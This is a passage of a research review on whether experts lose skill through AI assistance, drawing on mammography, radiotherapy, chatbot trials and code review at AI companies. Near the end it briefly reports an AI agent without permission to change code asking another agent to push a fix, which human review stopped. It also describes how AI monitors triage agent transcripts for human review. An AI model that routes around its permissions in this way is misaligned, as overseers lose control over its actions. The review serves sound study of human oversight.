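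The readers recalled fewer women in both groups. Their recall rate on the wrongly marked normal mammograms fell from 79% to 61%, a shift of about half a standard deviation. The same shift would have lowered sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. By this rough estimate, general reluctance to recall could account for 20 points of the 32-point fall in sensitivity, and something specific to those cancers, such as a less thorough search, for the rest. This assumes that a change in the criterion for recall affects both sets of mammograms equally, which may not hold with only 14 of each.

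Everyone also read the mammograms without AI first, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing them a second time. The readers had little experience with AI, which limits what the study shows about hospitals where AI is routine. But it does show that automation bias can develop within a few dozen mammograms read with an unfamiliar system.

Other reader studies suggest that looking at less of the breast is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom et al., 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent about a second longer on the lesion. They were also more accurate. The chance that they rated a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly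 chosen healthy breast rose from 93% to 97%.

The narrower search helped there because the AI usually pointed to the right place. A radiologist who searched the same way would do worse on any cancer the AI missed. Whether she does better overall depends on how often the AI misses a cancer, and researchers who choose their own mammograms set that rate.

### Screening trials

In trials within ordinary screening programmes, where AI errors occur at their natural rate, results have been better with AI. In the MASAI trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, were no more common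 with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

The interval cancers matter most here because they would include cancers that radiologists overlooked through automation bias when the AI left them unmarked. Automation bias may have caused some missed cancers, but in this programme the AI's help more than made up for them.

Cancer detection was also higher with AI in non-randomised studies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among 463,094 women in the German programme, 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women were detected with AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI.

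The gains from AI vary with experience. In a Singapore reader study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), AI raised the sensitivity of senior trainees from 55.4% to 64.1%. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. In Norway, software also helped less experienced endoscopists but not experienced ones.

Some AI systems now outperform the readers they assist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms and counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. The AI alone caught 54.1% of them and the first human reader 43.7%, at nearly the same specificity. Bainbridge described this situation, in which a person has to judge the output of a machine that does the job better than she does. A radiologist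 who overrules such a system whenever she disagrees with it will often be wrong, so some deference is sensible. But she also has to recognize when the system is wrong, and Taib's readers kept deferring to the AI on the cancers it missed.

AI support also changes how much reading radiologists do. In the MASAI trial, the number of readings fell by 44%. If a programme screens the same number of women with the same radiologists, each radiologist gets that much less practice. A programme that is short of radiologists may use the time saved to screen more women, in which case its radiologists would not get less practice.

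### Why people miss rare faults

About one in 200 women screened has cancer, and mammogram readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. *The message matters* cites estimates that radiologists miss 20% to 40% of cancers at first screening and lists rarity as one cause.

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, largely because they raise their threshold for recalling a patient. A radiologist who recalled one healthy woman in ten would call back about 100 women out of 1,000 to find four or five cancers. She soon has reason to recall fewer women, and will then miss some cancers. People may also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

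The trials already described show how far the criterion alone can move detection. American radiologists reading without CAD caught 87.3% of cancers and recalled 8.6% of healthy women, while Swedish radiologists in MASAI's ordinary group caught 73.8% and recalled 1.5%. The corresponding values of d′ are about 2.5 and 2.8, so the Swedish readers were, if anything, better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. They worked in pairs, which helps them, but their trial also counted cancers over a longer period, which lowers their sensitivity.

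AI can raise or lower the proportion of cancers among the mammograms a radiologist reads. If software clears the most obviously normal half, the proportion among the rest doubles. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, gives the increase as 0.4% to 0.8% in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He wonders whether radiologists would behave as if it were much larger. If they did, they would report suspected cancers more readily, and a hospital that counted only the cancers found might overlook a loss of skill.

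Software that marks suspicious places makes everything it leaves unmarked seem less suspicious. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the AI marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 900 of the 1,000 mammograms unmarked, only about one unmarked mammogram in 1,800 contains a cancer. At those odds, a radiologist can reasonably require strong evidence before recalling an unmarked case. In Taib's test, however, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the AI had passed as normal contained cancer, so the same habit led radiologists to miss many cancers.

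The habit of trusting unmarked images could also look like deskilling. A radiologist who has spent a year learning that unmarked images are almost always normal may keep that expectation when the software is down and every image is unmarked, including those with cancer. She would then find fewer cancers than she did before the AI arrived, even though her skill had not declined. No one has tested this in radiologists by checking whether their false recalls fall along with their detections. Warnings might help, because *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that telling people about the software's drawbacks reduced their over-reliance on it while preserving its benefits.

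### Unaided reading after months with AI

No published study appears to have measured experienced radiologists' unaided accuracy before and after months of AI use. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found none in radiology.

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is, judging by its title, the radiology study closest to this question. Eight radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, scored 150 chest X-rays for the severity of lung damage from COVID-19 without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the reading. Comparing these conditions can show what AI adds for people who are still learning, but not whether experts lose an ability they already had. Grading damage is also a different task from detecting a lesion that may or may not be present.

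Lehman and colleagues' figures provide indirect evidence that radiologists who used CAD for most of their work did no worse without it than radiologists who had never used it. Of the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, half used it for at least 93% of their mammograms. When the 107 read without CAD, they caught 89.6% of cancers. Sensitivity across all unaided readings, including those by 82 radiologists who never used CAD, was 87.3%, which implies about 86% for those 82.

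This is weak evidence against deskilling. The two groups worked at different clinics with different patients, and some of the unaided readings may date from before a clinic bought the software. Radiologists who dismissed nearly all of CAD's marks may never have depended on it, and current AI gives radiologists much more reason to depend on it.

A direct test would not be difficult. Taib and colleagues already have unaided scores from ten experienced readers who had barely used AI. If those readers went on to use it every day, the researchers could retest them after a year on the same mammograms, without AI. With ten readers and 40 cancers in the set, the test could detect a fall in sensitivity of about nine percentage points. A relative fall of about a fifth, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, would be larger than that for most plausible starting scores. Because readers might remember the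 cases, the researchers would also need a comparison group that had not used AI during the year.

### Radiation planners without their AI

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes experts in radiotherapy, a specialty close to radiology, who tried working without AI after months of using it. The study followed the first year of an AI planning system in the radiotherapy departments of a five-site hospital group. Staff use the system to decide how to aim radiation so that it destroys a tumour and spares the healthy organs around it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans.

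Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said that they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. As an "informal exercise" in a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without the AI. The dosimetrists finished it, but it took them longer than it used to.

Ehsan and colleagues give no times, no exact number of participants, no measure of the plans' quality and no record of how long the same people took before the AI arrived. The comparison seems to rest on memory. A planner whose software saves her 15% of her time will feel slow without it even if she has lost no skill. They attribute a remark about having "unlearned some optimizations" to a participant listed elsewhere in the paper as a physicist, so it is unclear whether either dosimetrist said it. The exercise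 provides far too little evidence for their claim of "demonstrable deskilling".

The exercise also tested how staff made plans, but other observations in the study bear more closely on how they checked them. The researchers watched one dosimetrist, who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand, stop at one or two after seeing the AI's. With fewer alternatives of her own, she had less to judge the AI's plan against. One physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right to him "even when they're not perfect". An oncologist said that he sensed something wrong with a plan less often than before. These impressions come from workshops about how AI was affecting people's work, where worried staff probably spoke most. But they describe staff becoming less likely to notice faults, which the hospital's figures for speed and plan quality would not have shown.

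A few participants found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another had the team guess the AI's output before running it, with a coffee for the closest guess. Guessing first makes people form their own idea of a good plan before they see the AI's. Casner's pilots might have kept their skills in a similar way, by following along with the flight computer. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether these participants were better than their coworkers at spotting a bad plan.

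## Short experiments that take a chatbot away

The radiotherapy planners said they slowed down after months with AI. In chatbot experiments, people have done worse alone after about ten minutes of help, the fastest reported fall in unaided performance. Most participants were online volunteers or students rather than experts, and most were solving problems rather than looking for errors. The experiments show how fast scores can fall, but experts may lose skill at a different rate.

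### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first trial, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems that got gradually harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave both groups the same three problems. The whole session took about 13 minutes.

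The second trial repeated the first, with a short unaided test at the start. The third used reading questions, five with the chatbot available and then three without. In every trial, participants could skip a problem at no cost, and the researchers counted a skip as a wrong answer. This is how people did on the final three problems:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved (had AI earlier) | Solved (never had AI) | Skipped (had AI earlier) | Skipped (never had AI) |
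|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the fall because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet that threshold with the chatbot's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot. The trial therefore compared the better three quarters of the first group with nearly all of the second. In the second trial, the researchers screened people on the unaided test instead and lost about the same share of each group. The gap between the groups was 6 points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

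Even the six-point gap may not be a loss of skill, because some of it probably comes from practice that the chatbot group missed. One of the three final fraction problems had also appeared in the earlier set, and anyone who got a problem wrong saw the solution. People working alone had therefore tried that problem themselves a few minutes before, while many in the chatbot group had only copied the answer.

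Scores also varied with how people used the chatbot. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had it. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The chatbot can't have improved the fraction skills of people who didn't use it, so this last group was probably more able or more motivated from the start, although the groups' scores on the opening test did not differ significantly. By the same reasoning, the low score of those who asked for answers partly reflects their ability or motivation at the start.

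### Giving up and losing an ability

Ability is what a person can do when she tries, and effort is how hard and how long she tries. A runner who walks the last lap because nobody is timing her has not lost her fitness. She can run the next lap if someone gives her a reason to, whereas lost fitness takes weeks of training to rebuild. Giving up also differs from a shift in criterion, in which a person still looks just as hard.

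People do not forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so reduced effort is the more natural explanation for much of what Liu and colleagues found. In each trial, people who had used the chatbot skipped more problems and solved fewer than the others, and the difference in skipping was about half the size of the difference in problems solved. Among the problems people attempted in the second trial, those who had used the chatbot got about 79% right and the others about 83%. That smaller gap could come from missed practice or, again, from reduced effort, since a person who has lost interest can type a careless answer instead of skipping. But skipping does not measure effort alone, because people also skip problems they cannot do.

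The researchers had told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had little reason to keep trying. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, did pay for performance, up to about $18 in gift cards. They gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to diagnose, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and then had everyone answer questions without it. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

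This fits the effort explanation, but the follow-up questions covered the same business problem, so the assistant may simply have helped people understand it. Nobody seems to have run the fraction trial with pay for correct answers, though it would be cheap.

### Judging real and fake news

Spotting fake news is closer to error detection than solving fractions is. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 American and British adults over four weeks, with sessions of about 40 minutes at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants first judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two AI-generated, on their own. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

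The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people had it. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this drop was on fake items. The researchers' trend estimates imply that over the four weeks, accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and by about 3 points on real ones, though the drop on real items could be due to chance.

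Participants did not recognise more of the real items as real, as they would have if they had only become readier to believe things. This suggests that they had become worse at telling real items from fakes. However, a mixture of carelessness and greater trust could produce the same pattern. Carelessness lowers accuracy on both kinds of item, while greater trust raises it on real items and lowers it on fakes, so the two effects could cancel out on real items and add up on fakes.

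Accuracy fell less on the judgements that participants made at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot. Compared with week 0, it was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, with an interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. More than half of the fall in accuracy after chatbot use therefore seems to have been limited to the minutes that followed it. Rani and colleagues attribute this to short-term dependence or fatigue, with some recovery between sessions.

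The study had no group that did the three sessions without a chatbot, so boredom with the task could explain part of the decline. The researchers also divided their 49 items among the sessions, and harder fakes in the last session would look like declining skill. They had also removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so the chatbot was almost always right and participants had little reason to check its answers.

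Participants did not necessarily notice this. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but later confident in the AI, and some of these said it had taught them to spot fakes. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a board game, where players who had used AI did no better than others once it was gone but rated their success higher.

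In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore to judge genuine photographs, some with false captions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get no correction, links to sources, a written explanation, or a chatbot that asked questions before giving a verdict. Right afterwards, the chatbot group had improved most at telling true from false, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

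A week later, without help, none of the groups had kept an advantage, and the chatbot group had declined relative to people who received no correction. Part of that decline is the early gain wearing off, since the chatbot group had gained the most. But in India, one of the three countries, the chatbot group declined about as much on claims it had never discussed with the chatbot, which hints at real harm there.

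### A study that measured confidence in checking

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. They asked respondents how confident they felt about checking, but did not measure how well they checked. The samples were 21, 36 and 23 people, and the membership changed between surveys.

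By the third survey, 96% of respondents used AI daily, up from 52% in the first. The share who felt able to check the solution to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. Only about 20 people answered in the first and last surveys, so chance could easily produce that drop. Students also made up 61% of the last sample and 43% of the first, so comparing the two surveys partly means comparing different kinds of people.

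Participants solved the same four mathematics problems each time, ranging from 20% of 150 to an optimisation problem. Their scores barely changed, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3% correct, but they could use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unaided performance. The article gives two figures for the hardest problem in the last survey, 47.8% and 13.0%, and the count of 11 correct answers out of 23 supports the first. On that problem, 94% of those who gave an opinion thought their solution was right.

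That is decent evidence of overconfidence, but the study cannot show whether anyone got worse at checking. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future researchers give participants deliberately faulty AI solutions and count the errors they find.

### Passing or lasting

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched a chatbot finish a task in seconds may come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it did before. That feeling should fade after some unaided work, which would make the fall temporary, although Liu and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The partial recovery between Rani's sessions fits this explanation, as does the absence of a fall among Cruces' paid participants. Trattner also lists an experiment on a decision-making task in which AI helped people while they had it and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

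In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. They did substantially better in the final round than in the first. In the final round, those who had asked for help gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

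The mechanism Liu and colleagues propose can also lead to a lasting decline. If each task handed to the chatbot makes the next unaided one feel harder, people will hand over more and eventually lose ability through lack of practice. Rani's sessions give this some support, because accuracy after the chatbot fell from one session to the next. If people had recovered fully each time, the dip should have stayed about the same size. But harder batches or boredom could also explain the fall, so this is more a reason to run a better study than a finding.

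Lasting effects are clearer among people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial of about 1,000 high-school students in which those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less, and that the gap remained weeks after the training ended. These are cases of never-skilling, where people fail to acquire a skill, so they are weak evidence about experts losing one.

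For people who already have a skill, a temporary drop in effort explains the results of these experiments better than a loss of ability. This is only modestly reassuring for an organisation whose reviewers use AI every day, because they may never get the break they need for their effort to recover.

### A test that could decide

An experiment that varied pay and retested people after a delay would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could first count how many planted errors people who check work professionally, such as programmers who review code, catch unaided. They would then randomly assign participants to check with AI, check without it or do unrelated work. Everyone would take a second unaided test immediately afterwards and a third test one or two weeks later, each on new material. Half of each group would earn money for every error they caught and lose some for every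 false alarm.

If the AI users had only stopped trying, those earning money should do about as well as the comparison groups, and everyone should have recovered by the later test. If they had lost ability, even those earning money would do worse than the comparison groups, and the gap would remain two weeks later. Repeating the whole cycle for several months would show whether the loss grows.

Trattner's proposed protocol contains most of this, including new material, a delay of 7 to 14 days, and comparisons with both unaided practice and no practice. He warns that a one-week test cannot establish effects over months. He also wants researchers to decide in advance how small a gap must be to count as no gap.

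In his own trial, 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some used an AI that gave its verdict first, some used one that showed evidence first, and some used sources alone. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims without AI. The difference between the two AI designs was too uncertain to interpret. The trial also could not show whether anyone had lost skill, because it had no group that went without practice.

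Sample size is the main obstacle to running these experiments with specialists. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap like the one in the second fraction trial. That is easy with online volunteers but nearly impossible with specialists. However, Liu's participants answered only three final questions each. Testing each specialist on a few dozen planted errors would measure their skill far more precisely, so a much smaller group would be enough.

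## Staff at AI companies who check AI-written code and experiments

Before a change goes into a company's software, another programmer normally checks it for faults and either approves it or sends it back. At AI companies, an AI system now usually writes the change, so the reviewer spends much of the day checking AI-written code.

### What people still check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but every extra line still needs a review.

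People could not keep up with code review. In March 2026, Anthropic called review a bottleneck in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* and reported customers' complaints that many changes got "skims rather than deep reads". AI agents now review nearly every change at the company. Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or "truly critical" code, according to its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026). People also read a sample of AI-approved changes, weighted towards the riskier ones.

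The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still reviews critical changes by hand and increasingly leaves the "outer layers" to automated review, the programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

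AI also does a growing share of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

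In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Across tasks of all lengths, agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25%).

People see very little of what the agents do along the way. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Radiologists still look at mammograms that their software leaves unmarked, but normally no one reads a transcript that the monitors don't flag.

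### Anthropic's study of its own staff

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analysed 200,000 Claude Code sessions from that February and August. Just over half of the respondents answered a notice in the company's chat channels. The rest were among 207 people sent direct messages, 31% of whom replied.

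On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code. In the session records, people stepped in less often in August than in February. The longest run of actions that Claude took on its own in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, although the tasks had become harder.

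Some interviewees feared losing their skills. One explained that an engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the bug, so the engineer misses that. Anthropic calls this problem a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators in 1983. One interviewee worried more about supervision than about the skills themselves, and a few said they sometimes solved a problem without Claude to keep their skills up.

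Others were less worried. One said the AI still made them think problems through and had sped up their learning. Another admitted to "for sure atrophying" as an engineer, but thought the skills could come back if they ever needed them.

These are self-reports, not measurements of skill. The researchers never gave anyone faulty code to see whether they could find the fault, and engineers may overestimate or underestimate how much skill they have lost. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins by asking for the respondent's name and then asks how much AI they used a year earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who gave their names may have been too positive about its product, and that people with strong views were probably more likely to answer.

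Surveys of this kind have a poor record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that another survey of Anthropic staff, about the use of the company's models, gave little evidence about risk (METR, 2026). METR objected to the sample size and coarse questions, among other things, and noted that accurate answers are hard to get. In earlier METR research that Anthropic cites, experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Engineers can check their speed with a clock but have no such check on their ability to notice bugs, so their opinion of that ability deserves even less trust.

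The study also predates most of the change. *When AI builds itself*, published later, describes an employee who had gone about five months without writing any code. Testing that person on faulty code would have been more informative than another survey.

### How many faults people catch

No published study seems to have measured how often experienced engineers catch faults in AI-written code, or to have tested them without AI before and after they had used it for a long time. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment on programmers and AI was about acquiring a skill, not losing one. The companies publish numbers about review, but these measure other things.

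Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The analysis covered only bugs that the company's engineers had missed, so it cannot show what share of serious bugs people catch.

The share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with automated review. That increase alone could mean that the AI reviewers find more faults or that they flag code more readily. Clinton writes that the agents must now prove each finding, which should limit false alarms. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how well staff detect errors.

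A third statistic, the success rate of Anthropic staff's sessions with Claude, is hard to interpret. Staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often. Another Claude model counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude's improvement surely explains most of this rise, since Claude also improved on tests with fixed answers. But if staff had become worse at noticing Claude's mistakes, they would also correct it less often, which would raise the success rate.

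The best-designed study of code review covers ordinary companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compares firms that had just adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. After firms brought in AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code without checking it. But a review can also take longer because it sits in a queue, and some of the comments may come from automated reviewers. The measures also leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

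*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

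*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on five short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, every time. The detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known rates. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a side issue about sorting and declared the function correct.

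Anthropic's security team also tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers before relying on them. It could similarly plant harmless bugs in its engineers' review queues. If it hid the AI's comments on a random half of them and repeated the exercise every few months, it would learn what its engineers catch without AI and whether that is falling. Clinton describes one real catch, in which an AI agent without permission to change code asked another agent to push a fix and human review stopped it. That is encouraging, but estimating a catch rate would also require counting the misses.

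### Checking an AI-run experiment

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method raises a model's score on a 1,000-question test from 80% to 86%. The reviewer has the agent's write-up, code and run records.

A reviewer starts by reading the code to see whether it does what the write-up describes. This resembles a radiologist's visual search, because most lines are sound and the faulty one looks much like its neighbours. A practised reader can recognise some faults by their pattern, such as a loop that stops one item early. Others look ordinary unless the reviewer knows what a number is supposed to mean, and finding those is closer to reasoning.

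The Decoder describes a project in which AI agents rewrote the statistics package bayesm to run faster. In one method, the agent inverted a control parameter, so the program used the reciprocal of each intended value, with little sign of the error in the output. Researchers found a separate bug only when they ran a calibration test on thousands of synthetic datasets. Such a test works because the researchers generate the data and so know what answer the program should give, but thinking of the right test also takes reasoning.

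Next she looks for leaks. A model's score means something only if the test questions weren't in its training data. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 questions were. The model could answer those from memory and get 80% of the other 700 right, for a total of 860. The whole improvement would then come from the leak. Finding exact copies only takes search, which a computer does better than she can. Finding other leaks takes reasoning about where the data came from, for instance when the agent chose its settings by looking at the test scores.

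People often skip this step even in published science. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some of the AI reviewers had read the papers' code, and one scientist confirmed a data leak that an AI had reported. A scientist said of another serious error that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find it. Several findings about one paper were themselves checked with Claude Code. Checking that way shows what a scientist can do with AI, which may be much more than she can do without it.

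She then checks the baseline, the old method's 80%. If the agent tuned the new method for days and ran the old one on its default settings, the comparison is unfair, because the old method might have reached 84% with equal effort. Every line of code could be correct, with no sign of the missing tuning, so she has to know how well the old method should do. Working that out takes reasoning that relies on having run such experiments before.

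Selective reporting is a related problem. Suppose the agent tried 20 versions of the new method, none of them truly better than the old one, and chance moved each score by about 1.3 points either way. The best of the 20 would then come out about 2.4 points ahead on average. To catch this, she needs the records of every run, including those missing from the write-up. Comparing the records with the write-up is a kind of search, but she also has to reason about how large a lead chance could produce in 20 attempts. The problem probably grows as experiments become cheaper, and the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026.

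Finally, she judges whether the result supports the claim. *When AI builds itself* describes Claude agents that studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97%. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a reviewer could have confirmed every line of the experiment and still been wrong about what it meant for larger models.

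Checking AI-written code and experiments is mostly reasoning, so the studies of endoscopists and radiologists apply directly to only a small part of it, mainly reading code. The rest is closer to the task of the airline pilots in Casner's simulator, who had more trouble judging their instruments than steering.

### Whether reviewing is enough practice

There is a good argument that AI companies need not worry much about staff losing the ability to find faults. An engineer who spends 70% of the job on review gets far more practice at it than she used to. On this view, her coding skill fades because she has handed over that work, while her ability to spot mistakes improves. The Yokohama endoscopists, who kept examining patients with and without AI, showed no decline over three years. Chen and Stratton's reviewers also seem to have been kept busy. This evidence is indirect, since neither study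 tested an engineer's ability to catch faults.

The argument also depends on how people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contends that overseeing AI agents itself degrades the overseer. It cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are a plausible reason why a full day of reviewing might still be poor practice at finding errors. This is a position paper, and its evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of work, such as essay writing.

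Practice also needs feedback, which can be easier to get on code than on experiments. If an engineer approves a bad change, the service may crash that week, and the company can trace the crash to the change and show her what she missed. But an experiment with a leak between training and test data appears to have worked, so its reviewer may never learn that she overlooked anything, much like an endoscopist who has missed a polyp.

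## How fast the skill falls and how fast it returns

No AI company has published a test of its reviewers' unaided skill, so estimates of how fast that skill fades must come from the other cases. The table orders those cases by how long people had worked with AI, or with older automation, before researchers measured them without it.

| Study | People | Time with the tool | Unaided performance | Compared with | Recovery tested |
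|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 585 online adults | About 10 minutes | Solved 71% of problems against 77% | A random group without AI | No |
| Rani and colleagues | 67 adults judging news | Three sessions in four weeks | Down 15.3 points just after AI use, 6.8 points before it | Their own first session | Partly, between sessions |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | About three months, on half of cases | ADR down from 28.4% to 22.4% | The same doctors earlier | No |
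| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced endoscopists | Roughly half a year | PDR-5 from 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant | The same doctors earlier | Yes, after removal |
| Ehsan and colleagues | "A couple of" radiotherapy planners | Most of a year | Slower, no figures | Memory | No |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | 53 endoscopists | Three years, on half of patients | No decline | A fixed standard | No, AI stayed in use |
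| Lehman and colleagues | 107 radiologists | Up to several years | Caught 89.6% of cancers against about 86% | Radiologists who never used the software | No |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57 airline pilots | Years | Long-haul captains' errors over twice those of short-haul first officers | Other pilots | No |

People who had used AI for longer did not lose more skill. Those who used a chatbot for ten minutes had a six-point deficit, while performance fell six points after three months of AI use in Polish clinics and did not fall after three years in Yokohama. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence, but the results do not fit a skill that declines at a steady rate.

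Only two of these teams tested people again after a gap without AI. Rani's participants had regained more than half of the skill they had lost by the start of the next session, and Pedersen's experienced doctors showed no clear loss. No researcher has measured a loss of skill among experts and then followed the same people to see whether they recovered.

### Why the Polish study gives no rate of decline

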